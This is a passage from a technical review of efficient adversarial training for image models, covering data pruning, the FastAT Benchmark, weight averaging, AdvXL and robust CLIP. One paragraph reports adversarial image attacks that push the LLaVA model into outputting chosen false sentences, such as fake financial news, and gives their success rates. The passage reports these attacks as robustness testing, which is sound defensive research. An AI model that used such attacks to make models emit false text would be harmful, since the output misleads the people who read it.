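Simpler rules for choosing which images to remove can do worse than random removal. In *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) removed images once, early in one-step training. Their loss-based rule removed equal numbers of the lowest-loss (easiest) and highest-loss (hardest) images. When 60% of CIFAR-10 was removed, AutoAttack accuracy was 33.54% with random removal and 25.32% with the loss-based rule, compared with 44.59% for the full dataset. Removing only the easiest images lowered accuracy the most.

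That is compatible with BulletTrain, which uses little computation to attack images the model already handles well but still trains on them. Easy images may need little or no attack while still teaching the model what a typical member of each class looks like.

The choice between dropping the unselected images and keeping them clean depends on the goal. When Dolatabadi and colleagues kept them in a ResNet-18 run, clean accuracy rose from 80.4% to 84.4%, but robust accuracy fell from 45.1% to 39.8%.

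### Importance in ordinary and adversarial training

Ordinary and robust models can rely on different features, so different images can be difficult for each. In a toy model from Kaufmann and colleagues, for example, each input has one robust feature, equal to +1 or −1, which usually matches the label. It also has many fragile features, each only slightly related to the label. With 900 fragile features, each has an average of 0.1 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1.

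The average of the fragile features gives the right label more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary model can use it. An attack that shifts every feature by 0.2 reverses the sign of that average but can't change the sign of the robust feature. An input whose robust feature has the wrong sign is therefore easy for an ordinary model and hard for a robust one.

In *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024) scored CIFAR-10 twice, once during ordinary training and once on attacked images during adversarial training. The score was dynamic uncertainty, which is how much the predicted probability of the correct class fluctuates from epoch to epoch. When they removed half the dataset according to each score, 37% of all images were in both removed halves. The overlap would be 25% for two random halves and 50% for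 identical ones.

The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 after retraining on the remaining images. Training on all of them gave 54.19%.

| Source of the scores | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.22% | 39.47% |
| Adversarial training, clean images | 50.10% | 33.86% |
| Adversarial training, attacked images | 52.58% | 41.04% |
| None (random removal) | 47.58% | 44.93% |

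Of the three kinds of score, those computed from attacked images worked best, but for removing half the data, random selection worked better than any of them. The scores also require a full adversarial training run on the dataset, so they save time only if later runs reuse them.

### Extending scores to synthetic images

Nieth and colleagues directly scored only the original CIFAR-10 images and 100,000 synthetic images, then estimated scores for two million other synthetic images. A separate vision network converts each image into a list of features. Each unscored image gets the average score of its nearest neighbours in that feature space, typically 12 to 35 of them.

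They kept one million of the two million images. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, AutoAttack accuracy was 63.13% with a random million, 62.29% with the highest-scoring million and 63.56% with the highest-scoring images from each class. The best result is only 0.43 points above random selection. Every run had the same number of training steps, so choosing better images didn't shorten training. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on all two million images.

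The estimates are also rough, correlating at 0.54 with the true scores on a separate set of 50,000 images. Removing half of that set gave 48.52% robust accuracy when the images were chosen by true score, 45.37% when they were chosen at random, and 42.11% when they were chosen by estimated score.

### Classes and rare images

Perturbing only selected examples could leave whole classes without attacks. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) tested the extreme case in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples* by attacking only one CIFAR-10 class throughout training. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for selected classes.

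| Class attacked in training | Car | Bird | Cat | Deer | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 53% | 41% | 60% | 81% |
| Cat only | 61% | 28% | 50% | 16% | 53% |
| Car only | 94% | 9% | 3% | 6% | 35% |

Robustness carries over to classes left unperturbed in training, but very unevenly. Perturbing cat images made the model more robust on trucks than perturbing car images did, so visual similarity is a poor guide to how well robustness transfers.

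Choosing individual images from the whole dataset worked much better. Attacking the hardest half of CIFAR-10 and leaving the rest clean gave 66.3% robust accuracy, compared with 69.0% for full adversarial training. A random half did about as well, while attacking the easiest images first did much worse. Losch and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than closeness to the decision boundary. Nieth and colleagues' gain from balancing classes supports this.

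Effects on rare images within a class are harder to assess because average accuracy can hide them. BulletTrain leaves an unusual image clean while the model misclassifies it. When Kaufmann and colleagues removed the images with the highest losses, which tend to be unusual or mislabelled, clean accuracy fell more than robust accuracy.

### How long scores stay valid

An image's kind changes during training. In BulletTrain's MNIST run, the share of robust images rose and the share of outliers fell, so an early choice of which images to perturb gradually goes out of date. BulletTrain and the margin rule avoid this by computing new scores for every batch.

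Coresets also benefit from frequent updates. In 200-epoch runs on 30% of CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that selecting the coreset nine times instead of four raised AutoAttack accuracy from 40.44% to 42.43% for one method and from 43.03% to 43.63% for another. The speed-up fell only slightly, from 3.15 to 2.93 for the first method and from 2.83 to 2.75 for the second.

### Savings on top of one-step attacks

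In one-step training, attacking only some of the images in each batch saves little or no computation. By the counts above, choosing half the images with a forward pass saves a tenth of the computation, and choosing them with a full pass makes training slower than attacking every image.

Dropping images still saves time because it removes their training passes too. Dolatabadi and colleagues cut a one-step CIFAR-10 run from 31.1 to 16.4 minutes with a 50% coreset. Robust accuracy stayed at about 48%, but clean accuracy fell from 86.2% to 82.5%. Removing images at random worked less well. Kaufmann and colleagues removed 20% of the images and cut training time from 30.2 to 25.6 minutes, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by five points. The fast training techniques of Wong and colleagues save more time and keep every image.

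## Fast methods compared under equal conditions

Papers on fast adversarial training usually retrain the competing methods, and the settings they use can affect results as much as the choice of method. For a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, Zhan and colleagues reported 46.72% AutoAttack accuracy and Jia and colleagues reported 48.93%, a larger gap than that between many fast methods. The FastAT Benchmark, which Pan and Yao published in April 2026, removes many of these differences in settings by running 19 fast methods and two versions of PGD training with the same code and settings. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) had earlier compared more than ten fast methods.

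### Why leaderboard entries can't settle the question

RobustBench tests every model the same way but lets researchers train it however they like. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench leads the entry for Mądry and colleagues by almost 30 points, but it used both 300 million synthetic images and a very large network, WideResNet-94-16. The leaderboard doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the network, the data or the training method. It also doesn't list training time or memory, which fast methods are meant to reduce.

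Synthetic training images may also inflate the scores. Pan, Tang and colleagues note in *Rethinking RobustBench* that the features of these images closely resemble those of the benchmark's test images. A model trained on near-copies of the test images would look more robust than it is on new images.

### The settings

The FastAT Benchmark uses every method to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close variant, PreActResNet-18, on Tiny-ImageNet. Training lasts 100 epochs with a batch size of 128, no added images, and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Label smoothing is 0.4, and the running average of the weights has a factor of 0.9995, as in Pan's runs in the section on catastrophic overfitting.

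After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images, 1,000 for each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy becomes the final model. Each method runs three times with different random seeds.

The table gives mean AutoAttack accuracy, training time in seconds and peak GPU memory for ten of the 21 methods. NuAT penalises differences between the model's scores for clean and attacked images across a whole batch. FGSM-RS-CS modifies FGSM with a random start to make training converge more smoothly. Pan and Yao don't name the GPU or give the number of PGD training steps, so the times are useful only for comparing methods with each other.

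| Method | CIFAR-10 | Seconds | GB | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds | GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 | 1.39 | 19.77% | 28,573 | 4.56 |
| PGD | 44.33% | 6,954 | 1.30 | 17.04% | 28,575 | 4.47 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 2,937 | 1.90 | 10.20% | 15,309 | 6.58 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 | 1.40 | 19.88% | 11,463 | 4.61 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 2,647 | 2.54 | 19.55% | 11,200 | 18.57 |
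| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% | 1,824 | 1.95 | 18.74% | 10,000 | 6.64 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 5,612 | 2.01 | 17.87% | 35,944 | 6.76 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 | 1.39 | 18.79% | 8,163 | 4.56 |
| Free training | 44.34% | 1,979 | 1.40 | 13.51% | 8,293 | 4.57 |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 1,996 | 1.39 | 14.87% | 8,109 | 4.56 |

LIET came within half a point of averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10 in 37% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, it took 40% of the time and scored 0.11 points higher, a lead too small to mean much with three runs. N-FGSM was faster still but lost 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and one point on Tiny-ImageNet. GradAlign took longer than PGD training on Tiny-ImageNet.

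LIET is also the only method on the Pareto frontier for all three datasets, meaning that no other method was both faster and more robust. However, it gives up some clean accuracy for this robustness. On CIFAR-100, LIET had 26.64% AutoAttack accuracy and 50.47% clean accuracy, while FGSM-PGI had 26.29% and 56.61%. Many users would accept the 0.35-point loss in robustness to gain about six points of clean accuracy.

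Storing perturbations raises FGSM-PGI's memory use on Tiny-ImageNet by 14 GB, to four times that of plain FGSM. One set of perturbations takes up about 4.9 GB at 32 bits per value, so the increase is nearly enough for three sets. The universal variants described earlier share starting points between images and need only about 4.6 GB.

| Starting points | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
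| One per image (FGSM-PGI) | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| One for the dataset | 49.44% | 25.84% | 18.90% |
| One per class | 49.55% | 25.85% | 19.19% |
| Chosen by features | 49.73% | 25.95% | 19.10% |

With equal settings, a separate starting point for each image is slightly better than shared starting points on all three datasets, so the apparent lead of shared points on Tiny-ImageNet in their original paper probably came from weight averaging. Sharing still saves a great deal of memory and loses at most 0.65 points.

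### How LIET works

*Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, which introduced LIET, builds on the idea of label leaking. After a collapse, some of the label information in one-step perturbations transfers between images, so adding one image's perturbation to other images can make the model assign them the first image's label.

LIET tries to isolate this shared information and stop the model from relying on it:

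1. For each class, take an FGSM step from a uniform grey image, using that class as the label. A grey image has no content of its own, so the resulting pattern reflects mainly the label.
2. For each training image, add or subtract the pattern for its class, with equal probability.
3. Take an ordinary FGSM step from there, and clip the total perturbation to the budget.
4. Update the weights on the result, with a penalty on the difference between the model's outputs for clean and attacked images.

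In the linear two-feature classifier from the first section, FGSM adds (−0.1, +0.1) to every "yes" input, and step 1 would find this same pattern. When LIET adds the pattern, the FGSM step pushes further in the same direction and clipping brings the total back to (−0.1, +0.1). When LIET subtracts it, the FGSM step cancels the subtraction and the input ends up unchanged. The pattern is then present only half the time, so the model can't depend on it. On real images, the gradient also depends on the image, so the FGSM step rarely cancels the subtracted pattern this exactly.

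LIET's code refreshes the patterns only every 10 or 20 batches, so refreshing them adds very little computation. LIET still took 31% longer than plain FGSM on CIFAR-10, probably because of its penalty. FGSM-PGI has a similar penalty and is almost as robust without removing label information, so we can't tell from the benchmark how much of LIET's result comes from the patterns.

### The effect of weight averaging

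Pan and Yao say they applied weight averaging to every method, but the first table has a separate row for PGD training with averaging, which would be redundant if plain PGD training also used it. Plain PGD training was probably the exception. Its peak memory is the lowest on all three datasets, 0.08 to 0.09 GB below plain FGSM. That gap is large enough to hold an extra 32-bit copy of ResNet-18's 11 million weights, which takes up about 0.045 GB. Pan also describes the benchmark's plain FGSM model as one that averaging rescued, which confirms that at least one of the fast methods used it.

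| Dataset | AutoAttack, no averaging | AutoAttack, averaging | Clean, no averaging | Clean, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.33% | 50.49% | 85.35% | 82.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.44% | 26.90% | 59.11% | 57.62% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.04% | 19.77% | 51.37% | 48.07% |

On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods beat PGD training when it is run without averaging, although free training does so by only 0.01 points, and none beats it when averaging is added. Pan and Yao's finding that one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training is therefore mostly a result of using a baseline without averaging, which the fast methods had.

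Averaging raised the robust accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 by 6.2 points and added about 1% to the training time. The ten best fast methods differ by at most 2.1 points, so averaging made a bigger difference than most changes to the attack.

The true effect may be smaller than 6.2 points. The 44.33% figure seems low for this network, since Jia and colleagues report 48.93% for PGD training. In LIET's original experiments, PGD training reached 48.68% without averaging and 50.26% with it, a gain of only 1.6 points. The benchmark's plain PGD runs may also have differed in another setting, such as label smoothing. Even 1.6 points is more than the gap between LIET and the sixth-best fast method.

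This benefit was known before most of these methods existed. In CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that a model with averaged weights reached about 50% accuracy under PGD-40 early in training and kept its higher accuracy for about 25 epochs. The paper suggested combining averaging with the one-step training of Wong and colleagues. However, *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) showed that averaged weights still lose robustness on test images late in training, after the learning rate drops, so it is still necessary to choose a checkpoint.

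### Differences between runs

ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to be locally linear, had a mean AutoAttack accuracy of 32.46% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points across its three runs. If two of the runs had about the same accuracy, these figures imply that both reached about 47% and the third about 3%. A paper that reported only one run could have presented ELLE as competitive or as a complete failure.

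The same calculation for the other tests gives a rough picture of the failed run:

| Test | Two successful runs | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73% | 88% |
| PGD-10 | 53% | 47% |
| PGD-50 | 52% | 37% |
| AutoAttack | 47% | 3% |

The failed run has the high clean accuracy typical of catastrophic overfitting, but its PGD-10 accuracy is only about six points lower than in the other two runs. The benchmark chooses checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy, which gave little basis for rejecting this checkpoint.

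A method can also be stable on one dataset and fail on another. ELLE's standard deviation on Tiny-ImageNet was only 0.21 points. NuAT had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of any fast method on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.18. But it averaged 14.41% on CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 3.29, and did even worse on Tiny-ImageNet.

NuAT may have failed more because of its settings than its design. Pan's own method includes a penalty based on NuAT's. On CIFAR-100, that method reached only 11.20% with the penalty strength of 4 used for CIFAR-10, but about 26% with a strength of 1. Using the same learning rate and schedule for every method doesn't ensure that each method's own settings suit every dataset equally well.

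### PGD accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy

SSAT is a one-step method that shortens the FGSM step for images where a smaller change already fools the model. On CIFAR-10, it had 51.46% accuracy under PGD-50 but only 38.33% under AutoAttack. The table compares it with other methods.

| Method | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.7 |
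| Free training | 75.20% | 48.83% | 44.34% | 4.5 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10% | 4.5 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.07% | 47.77% | 5.3 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 6.0 |
| SSAT | 84.80% | 51.46% | 38.33% | 13.1 |

SSAT has almost ten points more clean accuracy than free training and is 2.6 points more robust under PGD-50, but it is six points less robust under AutoAttack. The top two methods also change order, with LIET 1.8 points ahead of averaged PGD training under PGD-50 and 0.5 points behind it under AutoAttack. Older comparisons that used only PGD may therefore have favoured one-step methods.

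More PGD steps would probably not have fixed this. SSAT's accuracy fell by less than a point between PGD-10 and PGD-50, and was still well above the AutoAttack figure. The benchmark also includes CR, another strong attack, which Pan and Yao helped develop. SSAT's accuracy under CR was 38.32%. The two attacks' results were within 0.2 points of each other for every CIFAR-10 method except ELLE.

Pan found that mostly the same images survive AutoAttack across healthy models. For 16 such models, the average rank correlation between pairs was 0.82 on 500 validation images. Much of this overlap reflects ordinary difficulty, since an image's difficulty without any attack predicts its survival almost as well (0.79). Still, the overlap suggests that the successful methods produce fairly similar models, which fits their narrow range of scores. The collapsed model Pan tested had a correlation of only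 0.386.

### Larger budgets, larger networks and hidden collapses

The benchmark uses only a budget of 8/255, and the ranking can change substantially at a larger one. In LIET's original experiments on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, averaged PGD training reached 25.09% AutoAttack accuracy, LIET 25.22% and N-FGSM 22.50%. FGSM-PGI and NuAT, both ahead of N-FGSM at 8/255, fell to 0.11% and 0.13%.

A larger network can have the same effect. With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, FGSM-PGI reached only 1.54%, compared with 27.17% for N-FGSM and 27.33% for LIET. These were single runs, so the FGSM-PGI result may be due to chance, but on ResNet-18 it was one of the steadiest methods. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET and the universal variants of FGSM-PGI, so a replication by a group with no method in the comparison would be valuable.

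The benchmark's images are also small, at most 64×64 pixels, and it has no ImageNet results. GradAlign and FGSM-PGI already show that time or memory can quickly become a problem as images grow.

Weight averaging and the choice of the best checkpoint also make unstable methods look more stable than they are. Pan checked how long the averaged weights survived in 20 collapsed runs from this benchmark's released logs. Such a collapse often doesn't show in the final score, either because the averaged weights survived it or because the program kept an earlier checkpoint. Plain FGSM's 37.28%, for example, seems to come from an early checkpoint, since its clean accuracy of 69.17% is close to the 71.14% that Wong and colleagues got by stopping FGSM training early.

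Selection can also err in the other direction, by picking a model that has already collapsed. One checkpoint that Pan's program selected had 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. The cosine between its FGSM and PGD attack directions was 0.055, and Pan found that multiplying the validation score by this cosine would have rejected the checkpoint.

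## Training on web-scale image data

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used far more data than the FastAT Benchmark, with a training recipe called AdvXL. Their largest model has about a billion parameters and saw more than 5 billion training images, counting repeats. It reached 71.0% AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier model. It was trained with at most three attack steps per image.

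### Small images first, full size later

AdvXL trains vision transformers, classifiers that cut an image into square patches and process the patches together. In a name like ViT-B/16, the letter gives the network's size (B, L, H and g, from smallest to largest) and the number gives the width of a patch in pixels. Computation grows roughly in line with the number of patches, so halving an image's width and height cuts the cost of a pass to about a quarter. Training has two stages:

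1. In pre-training, the program shrinks every image to 112×112 or 84×84 and attacks it with one or two PGD steps.
2. In fine-tuning, it switches to 224×224 images and three PGD steps, but uses far fewer images.

The smallest run, ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1K, pre-trains on 256 million small images (200 epochs) with one attack step, then fine-tunes on 38.4 million full-size images. Pre-training takes two passes per image, each using a quarter of the compute of a full-size pass, so it is equivalent to 128 million full-size passes. Fine-tuning takes four full-size passes per image, or 154 million. The total of 282 million is about a quarter of the 1,178 million that PGD-3 would need on the same images at full size.

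Shrinking the images during pre-training reduces robustness somewhat. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 54.5% after pre-training on full-size images, 52.5% at 112×112 and 49.9% at 96×96. Dropping three quarters of the patches saves as much computation as shrinking to 112×112 but lowered accuracy further, to 49.3% when one large block of patches was kept and 46.5% when the kept patches were chosen at random. Wang and colleagues suggest that shrinking an image loses less information than dropping patches.

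The recipe doesn't suit every architecture. Swin transformers, which were among the most robust ImageNet models before AdvXL, process patches in windows of 7×7. By the last layers, a 112×112 image has only 3×3 positions left, which is smaller than one window.

### Captions in place of labels

Web images rarely have class labels, but many have captions. AdvXL uses two such collections, LAION-400M with 400 million images and DataComp-1B with about 1.3 billion. To train on them, it borrows the loss of CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors so that matching pairs end up close together. For a batch of n image-caption pairs, the loss is

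L = −(1/2n) · Σᵢ [ log( exp(tᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(tᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(vᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·tⱼ/τ) ) ].

Here vᵢ is the vector for image i, tᵢ is the vector for its caption, and τ is a learned constant. All vectors have length 1, so each dot product is a cosine similarity. The first term compares a caption with every image in the batch, and the second compares an image with every caption. The loss is low when each matching pair has a higher cosine similarity than the mismatched ones.

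The attack changes the images to raise this loss. Suppose a batch has two captions, "a dog" and "a cat", and a photograph of a dog has cosine similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 with them. With τ = 0.05, the second term gives the right caption a probability of 88%. If a perturbation changes the similarities to 0.22 and 0.26, the probability falls to 31%, and this part of the loss rises from 0.13 to 1.17.

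AdvXL uses a pretrained text network with fixed weights and trains only the image network. The text network's size made almost no difference to robust accuracy, which was 62.2% or 62.3% with each of three sizes.

### What each stage contributes

The table shows how the number of attack steps in each stage affected ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1K.

| Pre-training steps | Fine-tuning steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
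|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No fine-tuning | 68.5% | 39.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 71.8% | 52.5% |

Extra attack steps in pre-training brought no gain and slightly lowered clean accuracy. Fine-tuning was essential and added 13.2 points. Most of that, 11.3 points, came from fine-tuning on full-size images with a single attack step, and the stronger attack's other two steps added only 1.9. Wang and colleagues also tried using the fine-tuning compute for longer pre-training instead, which worked much less well.

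The one-step runs show no sign of catastrophic overfitting, which fits the ImageNet results of de Jorge and colleagues at 4/255.

### Results up to 5.12 billion samples

Every run in the next table ends with the same fine-tuning on 38.4 million images. That is exactly 30 passes over ImageNet-1K, and every run's training data includes ImageNet-1K, so fine-tuning probably used that dataset alone. ImageNet-21K is a larger labelled collection of about 13 million images. The compute figures are from the paper.

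| Model | Added data | Pre-training samples | Image size | Compute (10¹⁹ operations) | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 112 | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 112 | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 112 | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 112 | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 112 | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
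| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 84 | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 112 | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 84 | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Some pairs of rows differ in only one way. Replacing ImageNet-1K with ImageNet-21K raised the robust accuracy of ViT-L/16 by 1.4 points with the same number of samples, so more varied data helps even without longer training. Tripling the number of samples then added 2.2 points. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H gained only 0.2 points on ImageNet-1K but 2.2 on ImageNet-21K, which suggests that the larger network needs more data to be worthwhile. The last row changes the model, the data and the length of training, so its gain can't be attributed to any one of them.

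The best architecture also depended on scale. On ImageNet-1K, ConvNeXT, a modern convolutional network, reached 54.2% robust accuracy, compared with 52.5% for the vision transformer. With LAION-400M and larger versions of both networks, the vision transformer did better, reaching 62.2% compared with 58.5% for ConvNeXT.

For the final models, Wang and colleagues added a short round of fine-tuning on 6.4 million images at 336×336. ViT-H/14 then had 69.8% AutoAttack accuracy and ViT-g/14 had 71.0%, both with 83.9% clean accuracy. ViT-g/14 was also more robust than the best earlier model to types of perturbation it wasn't trained on. Its accuracy was 70.4% versus 56.2% with an ℓ2 budget of 2, and 46.7% versus 33.8% with an ℓ1 budget of 75, which limits the sum of the absolute changes.

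A clean accuracy of 83.9% is unusually high for a robust model. The highest among the 30 robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's study was about 81.5%. The published ImageNet classifiers that the study used for reference had a median of 82.6% and a maximum of 91.0%.

The ViT-g/14 run took about 12 times as much compute as the previous best robust model. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full resolution and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times more compute than this run. As a check, multiplying the number of images by the patches per image and the passes per image gives about 19 times if full resolution means 336×336, but only about 9 times if it means 224×224, the size of most fine-tuning images.

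### More data or stronger attacks

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, extra compute seems better spent on data than on attack steps, although this comparison is rough. For ViT-B/16, taking three attack steps instead of one during pre-training doubled the pre-training compute and brought no gain. For ViT-L/16, using ImageNet-21K and three times as many pre-training samples doubled the total compute and gained 3.6 points.

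The comparison has limits. Wang and colleagues varied the number of attack steps only for their smallest model and dataset. They pre-trained ViT-H/14 with two steps, and there is no one-step run for comparison. The perturbation budget of 4/255 is also small, and attacks with few steps do worse at larger budgets.

Reusing stored perturbations would have been little help here, because the longest run visited each DataComp-1B image only about four times.

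### Adversarial pre-training of CLIP

AdvXL produces ImageNet classifiers. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar recipe to train ΔCLIP, a general-purpose CLIP model that can classify images into any set of named classes without further training. ΔCLIP was trained on DataComp-1B, with a mixture of original and machine-written captions. The last column of the table shows each stage's estimated share of the compute, based on its numbers of images, patches and passes.

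| Stage | Image size | Samples | Attack | Budget | Estimated share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112×112 | 5.12 billion | PGD-2 | 4/255 | 52% |
| 2 | 224×224 | 512 million | PGD-3 | 4/255 | 28% |
| 3 | 336×336 | 128 million | PGD-4 | 8/255 | 20% |

By the same estimate, the total is about three times that of AdvXL's final ViT-H/14, and far more of it goes to the later stages. Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

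Earlier robust versions of CLIP took much less compute to train. TeCoA and FARE start from OpenAI's pretrained CLIP and briefly train it on adversarial ImageNet images. The table compares the models on ImageNet, Stanford Cars (photographs of car models) and EuroSAT (satellite images). Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the two PGD-based attacks in AutoAttack at 4/255.

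| Model | ImageNet | Stanford Cars | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 76.6% / 0% | 79.4% / 0% | 61.4% / 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% / 42.5% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 22.5% / 6.5% |
| FARE | 70.8% / 35.4% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 18.2% / 11.1% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% / 60.0% | 91.7% / 88.0% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

Brief training on ImageNet gave some robustness there but little on Stanford Cars, and it hurt clean accuracy on both of the other datasets. *Double Visual Defense* attributes this to overfitting on ImageNet, which is far less varied than web data. ΔCLIP avoided the problem on most of the 15 evaluation datasets, but not on EuroSAT, where it had the lowest robust accuracy of the three robust models. It is also a larger network with different pre-training data, so adversarial pre-training may not explain its whole lead.

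The researchers then used ΔCLIP as the image network of LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures. In a second round of adversarial training, PGD perturbs each picture to make the language model predict the wrong next word, and the model learns to predict the right one. The table gives accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs.

| Image network in LLaVA | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
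|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, with the second round at 8/255 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

ΔCLIP alone accounts for most of the robustness at 4/255. The second round helps mainly at 8/255, and it lowers accuracy on unattacked images by about five points. It took only about a day and a half on 32 GPUs, but it needs a robust starting point. The model broke down completely when the second round started from an ordinary CLIP.

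They also ran 5,000-step attacks designed to make the model output a chosen sentence, such as false financial news. With a budget of 16/255 and only 60 attempts per model, the attack succeeded every time against LLaVA with OpenAI's CLIP, in 65% of attempts with FARE, and in two attempts (3.3%) with ΔCLIP and the second round.

### Synthetic images for ImageNet

Image generators can also enlarge the training set. Earlier attempts to use synthetic data on ImageNet brought only small gains. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, scaled up both the synthetic data and the model, and reached 71.54% AutoAttack accuracy. Even with the extra data, the loss oscillated during training, which led to adversarial overfitting, and they had to change their training strategy to limit it.

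The result is 0.54 points above AdvXL's AutoAttack figure, which comes from 5,000 test images, as is usual on RobustBench. On a test of that size, the difference is 27 images, which is within the sampling error, so the two results are best treated as equal.

### Scaling laws on CIFAR-10

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted the first ones for adversarial training. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, using PGD-10 at 8/255. One of their formulas is

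L(N, D) = A / N^α + B(1 + F)^ζ / D^β + E(1 + F)^ε.

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. F is the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the synthetic images are from real ones, with 0 as a perfect match. The other letters are constants fitted to the training runs (ε here is not the perturbation budget). The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but the last sets a limit that only better images can lower.

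Training a model with N parameters on D images takes about 7,822·N·D operations. The usual figure for a language model is 6·N·D, with D counting words or parts of words. The constant is larger here because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in an image, and each image goes through ten attack steps. Under the loss formula, the best N for a given amount of compute C grows as C^0.48 and the best D as C^0.52. With 100 times the compute, the best model would be about 9 times as large and would train on 11 times as many images. With the worst synthetic images, a simpler fit gave exponents of 0.73 for N and 0.27 for D, so extra images helped much less.

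These fits showed that earlier record models were too large for the amount of data they trained on. The previous record model had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% AutoAttack accuracy. With the same compute, a model with 79 million parameters reached 71.59%. A larger run produced the 73.71% model at the top of RobustBench. That run took more than 10²¹ operations, the same order of magnitude as AdvXL's largest run, although CIFAR-10 images are only 32×32 pixels.

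The formula also predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of 2024. To test whether the limit was real, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best model. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had changed them so much that the original label no longer fitted. Excluding these images raises the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

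The close match between the two limits is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prediction extends about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run. The compute estimate also applies only to one family of networks and one training method. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using generated images and a vision transformer with a third of the parameters of the WideResNet-70-16 that had held the record. The scaling laws don't cover the trade-off between data and attack strength, since every run used ten attack steps.

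### Whether synthetic images inflate the scores

Nearly all of the top CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench trained on 20 million to 300 million synthetic images. To support their objection in *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan and colleagues showed that synthetic datasets are closer to the CIFAR-10 test images than the original training images are, and that the test images with the closest matches benefit most. Training on only the 1% of a synthetic dataset most similar to the test images gave about as much robustness as training on all of it.

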